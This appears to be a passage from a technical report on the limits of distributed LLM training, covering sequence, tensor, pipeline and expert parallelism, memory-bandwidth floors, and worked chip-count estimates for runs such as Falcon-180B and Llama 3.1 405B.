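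Sequence parallelism lets a developer put less than one sequence on each chip, but it adds communication in the attention layers. The feed-forward layers, which are the other large layers, process each token separately, so splitting the sequence barely affects them (*ParallelKittens*, 2025).

In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the results to weight those tokens' values. If one chip holds the first half of a sequence and another the second half, the second chip can't finish its attention layer without the keys and values of the first half. The backward pass needs a matching exchange, and both exchanges happen in every attention layer.

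*MCF* (2026) names two representative methods for this exchange, Ring Attention and DeepSpeed-Ulysses. In Ring Attention, the chips form a ring, and each chip keeps its own queries. Each chip computes attention on the block of keys and values it currently holds while passing that block to its neighbor. After the blocks have gone around the ring, every query has been compared with every key.

In Ring Attention, communication time grows quickly relative to computation time as the pieces shrink. With a sequence of N tokens on P chips, each chip compares N/P queries with N/P keys in each stage and passes on N/P keys and values. Doubling the number of chips therefore cuts the arithmetic per stage to a quarter but the data sent per stage only to half. *LoongTrain* (2024) reports a test with 128,000-token sequences on 64 chips in which communication took 1.8 times as long as computation. The test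 already used grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key and value, and this had cut the data volume to a quarter. If the ratio of communication time to computation time is proportional to the number of chips, communication would start to take longer than computation at about 36 chips, each holding about 3,600 tokens.

That break-even point depends on the links and the software. *ParallelKittens* describes a faster implementation of Ring Attention for eight chips. The new implementation ran 1.07 to 4.08 times as fast as the existing one and reduced the communication that chips could not overlap with computation to as little as 9 percent. Sharing a sequence within one node can therefore be efficient even when sharing it across many nodes is not.

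DeepSpeed-Ulysses divides attention among chips by head, since each head has its own queries, keys and values and can be computed independently. Before attention, the chips trade data so that each one holds the whole sequence for some of the heads. Afterward they trade back, so that each chip again has all the data for its own slice of the tokens. *DeepSpeed Ulysses* (2023) calculates that each link carries 4Nh/P numbers, compared with 4Nh for an earlier method used in Megatron-LM, where N is the sequence length, h is the width of the model and P is the number of chips. Traffic per link therefore stays constant if the sequence length and the number of chips grow in proportion.

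The number of attention heads limits how many chips Ulysses can use. According to *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025), each chip must store at least one complete key-value head for the entire sequence. Trinity Large has eight such heads, so Ulysses could spread one of its sequences over at most eight chips, while Ring Attention has no such limit. Sequence and tensor parallelism also compete for the same chips, according to the paper. A developer who uses a node's fast links for one has less capacity left for the other.

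In one published example, Arcee used sequence parallelism of degree 4 in its final phase to train on sequences of about 256,000 tokens. This put about 65,000 tokens on each chip, the same as the eight shorter sequences per chip in the main phase. If each group of four chips handled one sequence per step, the 2,048 chips would have processed 512 sequences, or 134 million tokens, which also matches the main phase. In this case, sequence parallelism would have kept the workload per chip constant as sequences grew 32 times longer, rather than shrinking it.

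Trinity Large's local attention layers also make splitting easier. They let a token look back only 4,096 tokens, so a chip needs only a short stretch of the preceding chip's text. For much longer sequences, the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) describes MiniMax's variant of Ring Attention, which handles packed sequences of up to about a million tokens.

### The memory-bandwidth floor

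Even if exchanging data between chips took no time, each chip would need a minimum amount of work to stay busy, because its arithmetic units are much faster than its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph express this difference in speed as a ratio. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second (each multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum) and can move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second to or from main memory. It must therefore perform about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves, or its arithmetic units will sit idle part of the time.

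Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MKN multiply-accumulates. At one byte per number, the chip reads MK + KN bytes and writes MN. Arithmetic and memory are in balance when

1/M + 1/N + 1/K = 1/299

If all three sides are equal, each must be about 900. In a language model, M and K are the sides of the block of weights on the chip and N is the number of tokens, so a chip with a larger block needs fewer tokens. For a block of 12,288 × 6,144 weights, the equation gives about 320 tokens.

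Training raises this minimum because the backward pass also adds up a gradient for every weight. For each microbatch, the chip performs one multiply-accumulate per token on each weight's gradient. It also reads the running total from memory and writes the new total back. If the microbatch has b tokens, arithmetic and memory are in balance when

b = C / B

where C is the arithmetic speed and B is the memory bandwidth in one direction, which is half the total. At 16-bit precision, a node of eight H100s performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second and moves 6.7 × 10¹² numbers per second in each direction. The floor is therefore about 590 tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the whole node as if it were one large chip. Each of the eight chips can hold a different part of the weights and work on the same tokens, so the node as a whole needs 590 tokens and not 590 for each chip.

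Below the floor, a chip does less arithmetic as the number of tokens falls, but its memory traffic stays the same because it still has to read and write every gradient. With 295 tokens, the gradient step takes as long as it does with 590, and the arithmetic units sit idle for half of that time. The forward pass only reads the weights, so it stays efficient down to about 300 tokens. Utilization therefore falls gradually below the floor.

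The floor has risen with each generation of Nvidia hardware because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. By the same calculation, it was 278 tokens for a V100 node and 401 for an A100 node. Actual runs have stayed well above the floor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the A100s that trained Falcon-180B processed about 2,048 tokens in each matrix multiplication, assuming four microbatches per pipeline stage.

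In a model without experts, a sequence of 8,192 tokens is about 14 times the H100's memory-bandwidth floor, so memory bandwidth would allow much smaller pieces. The one-sequence rule comes instead from the overhead of exchanging data for attention.

Mixture-of-experts models can reverse this. The floor applies to the tokens that pass through a given block of weights, and each expert receives only some of the microbatch. In Trinity Large, every token goes to 4 of 256 experts, so each expert sees an average of one token in 64. For each expert to receive 590 tokens, the chips that share the experts must together process about 38,000 tokens, which is more than four sequences of 8,192. This assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. If they don't, some experts will receive even fewer tokens.

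Both floors in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis are also optimistic because they cover only multiplications by weights. They leave out the additional data that the attention calculation has to move when a microbatch is much shorter than the sequence it comes from.

### Weights in on-chip memory

The 590-token minimum exists because the chip fetches the weights and gradients from main memory for every microbatch. Each chip also has a small, much faster memory on the processor. If the weights and their gradients fit there, they can stay in place for the whole training step, and the chips need to exchange the gradients only once per batch. Memory bandwidth then no longer sets the minimum.

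Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the minimum in that case at 16 tokens. The instructions for a chip's matrix units typically require each dimension to be at least 8, and with fewer tokens part of each unit would have nothing to calculate. Doubling the 8 to 16 lets the chip load the next group of tokens while it works on the current one, so the units don't have to wait.

Few configurations meet the condition. The on-chip memory of an eight-H100 node holds about 487 million numbers, and a replica needs room for two numbers per model parameter. Each replica of a 100-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 410 nodes, or some 3,300 chips. With ordinary links between nodes, spreading the weights across that many nodes would leave the chips idle while data crossed the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the weights fit in on-chip memory only with the faster links of Nvidia's SuperPOD,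 a system that joins many nodes at 4.5 times the bandwidth.

A floor of 16 tokens also leaves out the time a chip needs to start each multiplication. In the SuperPOD case, a node would finish the arithmetic for 16 tokens in about 0.14 microseconds. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed an A100 with Nvidia's standard software, even the smallest multiplications took at least about 4.5 microseconds, and they report that other chips are similar. The node would therefore be calculating for about 3 percent of the time. It would need roughly 500 tokens for the arithmetic to fill that minimum time, so with current software a floor of 16 tokens offers little advantage over a floor of 590.

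## How many chips can share one copy of the model

The number of pieces in the batch is one factor in the calculation, and the other is the model-parallel degree, the product of the tensor, pipeline and expert degrees. A developer can't maximize all three degrees because pipeline stages and experts need additional pieces of the batch to stay busy. Only tensor parallelism adds chips without using up the batch, and network speed limits how many it can add.

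### Tensor parallelism

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer of a model to two matrix multiplications. The first expands the list of numbers that represents a token from the model width to the feed-forward width, which is usually four times as large, and the second shrinks it back. Suppose a group of nodes splits each weight matrix into square blocks of side d, with one block per node, and processes b tokens at a time. For each matrix, each node then performs d²b multiply-accumulates in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass, or 6d²b in total for the two matrices.

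After a multiplication, each node has only part of every sum. Nodes that hold neighboring blocks must add their partial results together and share the totals, an operation called an all-reduce. For each number in the result, a node receives about two numbers over the network. The result has d × b numbers, and each layer needs four such exchanges, so the node receives 8db numbers in all. Arithmetic and communication take equally long when

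6d²b / C = 8db / B_net, or d = 4C / (3B_net)

where C is the node's speed in multiply-accumulates per second and B_net is the amount of data it can receive, in numbers per second. The number of tokens cancels out, because more tokens mean more arithmetic and more traffic in the same proportion. A smaller microbatch therefore doesn't change the smallest useful block.

For an eight-H100 node, C is 3.96 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision. Over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, the node receives 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, so the smallest useful block has a side of about 26,400. SuperPOD links are 4.5 times as fast, which reduces the side to about 5,900. This makes the block's area about 20 times smaller, so about 20 times as many nodes can share a matrix.

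The number of nodes that can share a layer is the model width times the feed-forward width, divided by the area of the block. In the simplified model, this width product equals the number of parameters divided by twice the number of layers if there are no experts. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 100 layers has a width product of 5 billion, or about 35,000 × 141,000. Each of its layers can be split across about 7 nodes (57 chips) on InfiniBand, or about 145 nodes (1,160 chips) with SuperPOD links.

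These counts are approximate. The formula assumes many nodes, so it underestimates small counts. Counting the exchanges exactly raises the trillion-parameter model's limit on InfiniBand from 7 nodes to 14. Falcon-180B's width product is 604 million, less than the 697 million in a single block, so the formula suggests that its layers can't fill even one H100 node. But a developer could split only the feed-forward width and leave the model width whole, which would halve the number of exchanges and let about four nodes share each layer.

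The other simplification is to assume that chips calculate and communicate at the same time. How To Scale Your Model points out that the next multiplication on the same tokens can't start until the exchanges in tensor parallelism finish. A chip can avoid waiting by working on another microbatch. Otherwise, a node with the smallest useful block spends only half its time calculating. To calculate 80 percent of the time, it would need a block with sides four times as long, so only one-sixteenth as many nodes could share the matrix.

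### Pipeline parallelism

In a pipeline, the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch has passed through all the others, and the first stage waits in the same way during the backward pass. With P stages and m microbatches per step, the share of time that each stage sits idle is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, each stage of the pipeline is idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48 percent. With 64 microbatches, the idle time falls to 15/79, or 19 percent. A pipeline needs about four microbatches per stage to keep its idle time below 20 percent.

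Developers can also reduce idle time by interleaving, in which each chip holds several separate groups of layers and every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With four passes per microbatch, a pipeline with 16 stages and 16 microbatches is idle 19 percent of the time, the same as an ordinary 16-stage pipeline with 64 microbatches. The chips then send about four times as much data between stages, but this is usually worthwhile because pipeline traffic is light.

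*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove nearly all the idle time. In the backward pass, each stage computes gradients with respect to its input and its weights. The preceding stage is waiting for the input gradient, but the weight gradient isn't needed until the end of the step. An ordinary schedule computes both together, which delays the preceding stage. Qi and colleagues split them and postpone the weight gradients to times when the chip would otherwise be idle.

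The first stage must also have enough forward work to last until its first gradient comes back. If every operation takes one unit of time, the first microbatch takes P units to pass through all P stages, and its gradient takes another P − 1 to return to the first stage. The first stage can start 2P − 1 microbatches in that time, so the schedule needs at least that many, or 31 for 16 stages. In practice, operations take unequal times, and Qi and colleagues say that 3P microbatches are typically enough.

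They tested the schedules on up to 32 Nvidia A100 chips. For a 14.6-billion-parameter model with 16 stages and 64 microbatches, they calculated from measured operation times that chips would be idle 20.8 percent of the time under the ordinary schedule, close to the formula's 19 percent, and 0.5 percent under the new one. In the actual run, the new schedule was about 23 percent faster, but it used 51 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 32 because each stage must keep intermediate results for more microbatches. A variant that gives each chip one early and one late group of layers removed most of the idle time with about as much memory as the ordinary schedule.

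Removing the idle time also required changing the end of the training step, when developers usually check the whole model's gradients for errors and excessive size before updating the weights. This check makes every stage wait for the others. Qi and colleagues let each stage update its weights immediately and undo the update if the check later fails. The training losses were bit-for-bit identical to those of the ordinary schedule.

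### Why depth nearly cancels out

Even without idle time, pipeline stages hardly raise the maximum number of chips. A replica with P stages needs about 2P microbatches, which then can't go to other replicas. Suppose a batch splits into 512 microbatches and there is no tensor parallelism. With one chip per replica, 512 chips can work. With 16 stages and 32 microbatches per replica, the batch is enough for 16 replicas, or 256 chips. With 64 stages and 128 microbatches per replica, it is enough for 4 replicas, which is again 256 chips.

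Introducing a pipeline thus roughly halves the number of chips that can be used, and adding more stages barely changes that number. The ordinary schedule, with four microbatches per stage, would allow about 128 chips in the same example. Multiplying any of these numbers by the tensor degree gives the number of chips in the run. Because the tensor degree depends on the model's width, the limit depends on the width and the batch size but not on the number of layers.

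Depth still matters if the number of parameters is fixed, since a deeper model must be narrower. A trillion-parameter model with 200 layers has half the width product of one with 100 layers and can use half as many chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to the models in the Chinchilla study, in which the number of layers grows as about the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. Extrapolated to 1 trillion parameters, the rule gives about 153 layers, which would lower the tensor degree on InfiniBand from 57 chips to about 37. They found little research on how much quality a model loses when it is made wider and shallower, so it is unclear how far developers could go in that direction to use more chips.

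Developers use pipelines despite the loss of half the pieces because one-chip or one-node replicas are rarely practical for large models. Besides running into the memory limit, such small replicas can spend more time exchanging gradients than computing them. For each weight, a replica performs three multiply-accumulates per token, and its chips receive about two numbers per step to combine the gradients. On H100 nodes with InfiniBand, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the replica processes at least 13,200 tokens per step. A single sequence of 8,192 tokens is too few, but a 16-stage replica that processes 32 such sequences has about 20 times the minimum.

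Pipeline stages also exchange little data, only one list of numbers per token in each direction at each boundary. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated which mix of methods minimizes the total network traffic of a large training run whose model has no mixture-of-experts layers. They found that the best tensor degree grows as the square root of the number of chips, and the best data and pipeline degrees each grow as the fourth root. With 16 times as many chips, the tensor degree should grow fourfold and the other two should double.

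### Expert parallelism

Comparing two models with the same number of layers and the same total number of parameters shows how many chips expert parallelism contributes. One model has no experts. The other is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's parameters among E experts and sends each token to one of them. Each layer has the same number of weights in both models, so the same number of chips can share it if every chip holds equally many weights.

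Each of the E experts receives only 1/E of the tokens in a microbatch, so if the microbatch was just large enough to keep the chips busy in the dense model, it must be E times as large here. The batch then divides into 1/E as many microbatches, and the run can use 1/E as many chips. With 16 experts, the critical batch size would have to be 16 times as large to make up for this.

In practice the penalty starts later when each microbatch holds at least one whole sequence. On H100s, up to about 14 experts could share a sequence of 8,192 tokens without leaving the chips short of work. Trinity Large, which sends each expert one token in 64, needs several such sequences per microbatch, which reduces the number of pieces accordingly.

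Comparing models by total parameters also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they need only 1/E as much arithmetic per token, and a run with less arithmetic needs fewer chips to finish in three months. If both models use the same total compute and train on 20 tokens per parameter, the mixture-of-experts model has more parameters, and the number of chips it can use falls only with the square root of E. With 16 experts, it could use a quarter as many chips, and would need a critical batch size four times as large to use the same number. If the two models use the same number of parameters for each token, the limit is the same for both.

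No published measurement settles whether the critical batch size grows with the number of experts. Arcee's very large batches for Trinity Large are consistent with such growth, though Muon could also be part of the reason. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training dense and sparse models on H100 nodes with InfiniBand. In the simulations, three-month runs kept 80 percent of a single chip's utilization up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse ones. They stress that these results depend heavily on their assumptions about how batch size and model shape grow.

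The analysis is optimistic about communication between experts because it assumes that each token goes to only one expert. A token's data can then travel to its next expert and its next pipeline stage in a single transfer. When a token goes to several experts, as in Trinity Large, the chips must also combine the experts' outputs, which adds traffic similar to that of tensor parallelism.

### Current racks and pods

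Nvidia's newer systems use fast links to join 72 chips in a rack, compared with eight in an H100 node, and each rack counts as one large node in the table. One petaflop per second (PFLOPS) is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP. All speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| System | Chips | Speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Network out of the system, one way (TB/s) | Side of the smallest useful block |
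|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 node, InfiniBand | 8 | 7.9 | 27 | 0.4 | 26,400 |
| H100 node, SuperPOD | 8 | 7.9 | 27 | 1.8 | 5,900 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 576 | 7.2 | 33,300 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 | 1,400 | 16.2 | 23,700 |

The specifications for the GB300 rack come from NVIDIA, except for its speed. NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOPS, but the table uses 180 because training mostly multiplies dense matrices, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 2.5 PFLOPS per chip for those. For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA states the dense speed. It gives the network bandwidth for both directions together, so the table shows half of it.

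The side of the block is about the same length for a rack as for an H100 node on InfiniBand, but 72 chips share the block instead of 8. Each chip's share therefore shrinks from 87 million weights to about 15 million on the GB300 rack. By this measure, about 320 GB300 chips could share each layer of the trillion-parameter model, compared with 57 H100s, and each GB300 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

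For Vera Rubin, the links inside the rack are the tighter limit. Each chip can receive 1.5 terabytes per second from the others, so the same formula applied to a single chip gives a block with a side of about 3,560, or nearly 13 million weights. Seventy-two such blocks make a square with a side of about 30,000, larger than the 23,700 in the table, so the trillion-parameter model could use about 395 Rubin chips per layer. The SuperPOD figure of 5,900 is also optimistic, because it ignores the traffic between the eight chips of a node.

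These results assume 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, NVIDIA lists 1,260 PFLOPS for the Rubin rack, more than four times its 16-bit speed, while the links carry only twice as many numbers per second. The side of each chip's block therefore grows to about 7,800, and only about 83 chips could share a layer of the trillion-parameter model. The token floor rises from about 410 tokens to 900. On the GB300, switching to 8 bits doubles both the arithmetic speed and the numbers the links carry per second, so the smallest block stays the same. A newer rack therefore doesn't always let more chips share a model, although each Rubin chip does much more work.

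Google links far more chips together than Nvidia does. A pod of Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, has 9,216 chips with a combined speed of 42.5 exaflops (42,500 PFLOPS), according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes Ironwood's successor for training, TPU 8t, which comes in pods of 9,600 chips. Each TPU 8t chip has a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second and performs 12.6 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision.

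The links between TPU 8t chips are twice as fast as Ironwood's. If Google's figure for Ironwood refers to 8-bit arithmetic, and TPU 8t runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones, TPU 8t computes only about 37 percent faster at the same precision. The side of the smallest useful block is then about a third shorter, so roughly twice as many chips can share a matrix. Google's training chips have moved in the opposite direction from Rubin at 8 bits.

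A pod's chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbors along three axes and the ends of each axis join up. A chip uses its full bandwidth only when it communicates along all three axes. The formulas in How To Scale Your Model imply that on the older TPU v5p, splitting only the feed-forward width along one axis requires each chip to hold a slice at least 2,550 numbers wide, which limits the trillion-parameter model to about 55 chips. Using a second axis would allow more chips but leave less bandwidth on that axis for combining gradients.

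Pods of this size can hold complete copies of the model, so a developer can keep the frequent exchanges within each copy on fast links. Google did this with the first version of Gemini, using model parallelism within each pod and only data parallelism between pods, according to UvA DL Notebooks' *Tensor Parallelism*, from a University of Amsterdam course. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google can also divide a TPU 8t pod into slices of any size or shape, so the pod's size need not determine how many chips share one copy.

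## Calculating the ceiling: worked examples

For two large runs, the developers have published the batch size and the number of replicas, pipeline stages and chips per stage, so anyone can calculate how close each run came to its limits.

### Falcon-180B and Llama 3.1 405B

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes how its developers trained Falcon-180B on Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens. The developers divided it among 64 replicas, gave each replica 8 pipeline stages and spread each stage over the 8 chips of one node:

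64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips

A replica couldn't have fitted in a single node because its weights, gradients and share of the optimizer's data took up 765 gigabytes, the memory of about 20 of these chips.

Each replica received 32 sequences per step, or 32 microbatches of one sequence each. An ordinary eight-stage pipeline with 32 microbatches sits idle 18 percent of the time. Splitting the same batch across twice as many replicas would have left each with 16 microbatches and raised the idle time to 30 percent. If a microbatch can't be smaller than one sequence, the run was therefore at its ceiling.

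The network also left little room to add chips. Amazon gave each chip 50 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, a quarter of what the best A100 clusters had. At that speed, exchanging gradients takes longer than the arithmetic if a replica processes fewer than about 33,000 tokens per step, and Falcon's replicas processed 65,536. The developers report that bandwidth had only a limited effect on training speed, mostly by slowing this exchange. Memory bandwidth was much less limiting. An A100 node needs only about 400 tokens at a time to stay busy, so by that measure the batch could have supplied about 42,000 chips, ten times as many as the run used.

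*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same details for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For the main part of the run, Meta used batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens, which is the middle case of 17 million. The configuration was

128 replicas × 16 stages × 8 chips = 16,384 chips

Each replica had 16 sequences for its 16 stages, or one microbatch per stage. In an ordinary pipeline the chips would have been idle 48 percent of the time, so Meta used interleaving, which sends each microbatch through the pipeline several times. Four passes would cut the idle time to 19 percent, and eight would cut it to 10 percent. Most stages have eight layers, but Meta removed one each from the first and last stages because they also handle the model's input and output. This gives the model 126 layers.

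Falcon and Llama both used batches of 2,048 sequences, so the one-sequence rule gives both runs the same limits. Each pipeline stage in the table runs on one node of eight chips.

| Microbatches per stage | Pipeline schedule | Largest number of chips | Run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary | 4,096 | Falcon-180B |
| 2 | Zero-bubble | 8,192 | |
| 1 | Interleaved | 16,384 | Llama 3.1 405B |

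Llama's run was thus at the limit of the most efficient schedule in the table. Meta's software could also run with fewer microbatches than stages, but some stages would then have been idle between passes. Based on the memory-bandwidth floor, the batch was large enough for about 114,000 H100s, seven times as many as Meta used.

Adding chips had already become slightly less efficient. Meta also trained with 8,192 chips and 64 replicas at the same batch size, and each chip performed 430 trillion FLOP per second, 43 percent of its peak. With 16,384 chips, each performed 400 trillion, or 41 percent. Doubling the number of chips therefore made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributes the loss to the smaller number of sequences per replica.

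Toward the end of the run, Meta used sequences of 131,072 tokens, so the same batch held only 128. With eight replicas, 16 stages and eight chips per stage, the run could have used only 1,024 chips. Meta split each sequence over 16 groups of chips, which let the run use 16,384 chips again, at 38 percent of peak speed. Each group collected all the keys and values it needed before computing attention. The chips have to wait for this, but Llama's keys and values are small enough that the delay hardly matters.

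Both teams started with smaller batches. Falcon's developers increased the batch size over the first 100 billion tokens and could add replicas as it grew. Meta started with a batch of 4 million tokens, soon doubled it, and doubled it again after training on 2.87 trillion tokens. A run that increases its batch size as the critical batch size rises can't use all its chips from the first day.

### The combined formula

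A more general calculation replaces these design choices with the limits of the hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every layer is its own pipeline stage and that a pipeline needs two microbatches per stage. If the batch has b tokens, a node needs at least b′ tokens at a time and the model has L layers, the number of replicas is b/(2Lb′). Each replica has L stages, so L cancels when the two are multiplied. What remains is

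nodes = (b / 2b′) × (d_ff × d_model / d′²)

d_model is the model's width, d_ff is its feed-forward width, and d′ is the side length of the smallest block of weights that keeps a node from waiting for the network. The left fraction is half the number of microbatches in the batch, and the right fraction is the number of nodes that can share a layer.

For a node of eight H100s on InfiniBand, b′ is 591 tokens and d′ is about 26,400, so the smallest block has 697 million weights. Each of Llama's feed-forward matrices is 16,384 by 53,248, so it has 872 million weights, or 1.25 blocks. This fits Meta's choice of a single node per stage.

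For Falcon-180B, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a width of 12,288, which gives a product of 604 million. The developers report a width of 14,848, which must be right. With the usual fourfold feed-forward width, it would make a model of about 176 billion parameters, while 12,288 would make one of only 121 billion. The corrected product is 882 million, so on H100 nodes with InfiniBand, Falcon's layers would have filled one node but not two.

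Now take a dense model of 12.5 trillion parameters with 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens. The width product is 12.5 trillion divided by 200, or 62.5 billion, so 89 nodes can share each layer. The number of replicas is 4 million divided by 2 × 100 × 591, or about 34. The run can therefore use

34 replicas × 100 stages × 89 nodes ≈ 300,000 nodes

or 2.4 million H100s.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size trains on 250 trillion tokens. Each token takes three multiply-accumulates per parameter, so the run needs about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At full speed, 300,000 nodes would finish it in about 90 days.

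### Ceilings for two model sizes

The table gives the number of H100s that 100-layer dense models of two sizes can use. The rows with a floor of 591 tokens, set by memory bandwidth, use the formula unchanged. In the other rows, a microbatch holds at least one whole sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 13.9 times that floor and so cuts each ceiling by a factor of about 14.

| Parameters | Smallest microbatch | 4 million tokens per batch | 17 million | 60 million |
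|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 591 tokens | 190,000 | 830,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 14,000 | 60,000 | 210,000 |
| 12.5 trillion | 591 tokens | 2.4 million | 10 million | 36 million |
| 12.5 trillion | 8,192 tokens | 180,000 | 740,000 | 2.6 million |

The rows with whole sequences are closer to how developers train today, since Falcon and Llama had reached that limit. The other rows apply only if developers can split sequences into pieces of about 600 tokens without losing much time to the extra communication, and no published run has come close to that.

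The ceilings don't depend on how long the run lasts, so a run at its ceiling could take days or years. On 190,000 H100s at full speed, the trillion-parameter model would process its 20 trillion tokens in about a week, compared with about 100 days on 14,000. With whole sequences and a batch of 4 million tokens, the 12.5-trillion-parameter model can use only 180,000 H100s, and training on them would take about three and a half years.

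For a given batch size, the ceiling grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of chips needed to finish in three months grows with the square of that number, because a larger model also trains on more tokens. The two are equal at one model size, which sets the ceiling for a three-month run. With whole sequences and a batch of 4 million tokens, that size is about 0.9 trillion parameters, on 13,000 H100s. At 17 million tokens it is 3.9 trillion parameters on 230,000 H100s, and at 60 million tokens it is 14 trillion parameters on 2.9 million H100s. A batch 15 times as large thus allows 225 times as many chips, because the model can also be 15 times as large.

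### The same model on racks of 72 chips

The limits differ for newer hardware. Nvidia's GB300 rack of 72 chips counts as one large node in the formula, with a smallest block about 33,300 on a side and a floor of about 625 tokens. Both numbers are a little higher than for a node of eight H100s, so a batch supplies fewer racks than nodes. The dense model of 12.5 trillion parameters with a batch of 4 million tokens can use

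32 replicas × 100 stages × 56 racks ≈ 180,000 racks

This is 13 million chips, more than five times the number of H100s.

With one whole sequence per microbatch, the ceiling is about 13,700 racks, or 990,000 chips. Training the model in three months takes about 13,200 racks running at full speed. A run on GB300 racks with a batch no larger than Falcon's could therefore keep nearly a million chips busy for three months without splitting any sequences. The corresponding ceiling for H100s on InfiniBand was 13,000. This comparison slightly overstates the rack's advantage, because the formula ignores traffic inside the node, and the links between chips on the GB300 are also close to their limit.

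### The full simulation

The formula treats each constraint separately and assumes that chips run at full speed until they reach one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulation that calculates how fast a cluster would train. For a given amount of training compute, it uses fixed rules to set the model's width, depth, batch size and training data. It then tries every way to divide the work among a given number of chips and keeps the fastest. It searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

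The simulation includes several effects that the formula leaves out. It models each level of a chip's memory and the main memory, and it adds the time a chip needs to start each multiplication. It uses the peak speeds that chips sustained in tests, because hot chips run slower than their specifications. It gives links within a node and links between nodes separate bandwidths and delays. Transfers can overlap with arithmetic, except for the gradient exchange and the traffic while a pipeline fills and empties.

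The simulation also assumes that chips never fail, that memory is always sufficient, and that the network between nodes is flat, meaning any node can reach any other at the same speed. In Meta's network, by contrast, groups of 3,072 chips had full bandwidth among themselves, but the links between groups carried only a seventh as much traffic as the chips could send. Like the formula, the simulation leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another. All of these omissions make the results optimistic.

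For dense models on H100s with InfiniBand, utilization drops below 80 percent when the training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, a run of that size needs about 2.6 million H100s, close to the 2.4 million in the worked example. The threshold is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for A100s, which are much slower but have more bandwidth relative to their speed. If the H100s' fast links connected every chip in the cluster, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 20 times as high as with InfiniBand.

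The simulation agrees with the formula but uses a batch larger than 4 million tokens, so the agreement is not evidence for that batch size. Its batch starts at 4.2 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows as the 1/6 power of compute, reaching about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, between the middle and high cases. The rule for depth gives about 590 layers at that point, compared with 100 in the worked example. The ratio of batch size to layers limits a three-month run, and it is about 45,000 tokens per layer in the simulation and 40,000 in the example. A developer who could use a batch of 27 million tokens in a model of 100 layers could train with much more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time.

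Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used the same model to calculate the largest run possible on 2012 hardware, using Nvidia's GTX 580, the gaming chip on which researchers trained the image-recognition network AlexNet. A three-month run could have reached about 10²⁶ FLOP while staying above 80 percent of sustained speed, with 1,024 replicas, 32 stages and 512 chips per stage, or almost 17 million chips. Together, those chips have about the same peak speed as 27,000 H100s. The maximum number of chips therefore depends on the kind of chip, and it is higher for slow chips because each needs less data to stay busy. Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess the network and startup delays, so the figure is rough.

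### Other rules for batch size

The batch-size rule matters more than any other input. The faster the batch size grows with the size of the run, the more chips a larger run can use, and those chips make a still larger run possible.

Epoch AI repeated the simulation with the law of Zhang and colleagues, and utilization started to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 150 times the baseline figure. With DeepSeek's rule, it started to fall at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the baseline.

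| Growth of the batch size | Start of the fall in utilization | Batch size at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 power of compute (baseline) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 27 million tokens |
| 0.47 power of training tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 340 million tokens |
| 0.327 power of compute (DeepSeek) | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 8 billion tokens |

For the two larger results, the batch sizes in the last column, which are calculated from the rules, go far beyond the evidence. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would use about 3 quadrillion training tokens, about 130,000 times as many as the longest run that Zhang and colleagues measured. The DeepSeek case requires about 100 quadrillion tokens and a batch 60 times as large as the largest that Arcee used for Trinity Large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this scenario rather optimistic and note that DeepSeek trained many of the models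 behind its rule on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla study recommends.

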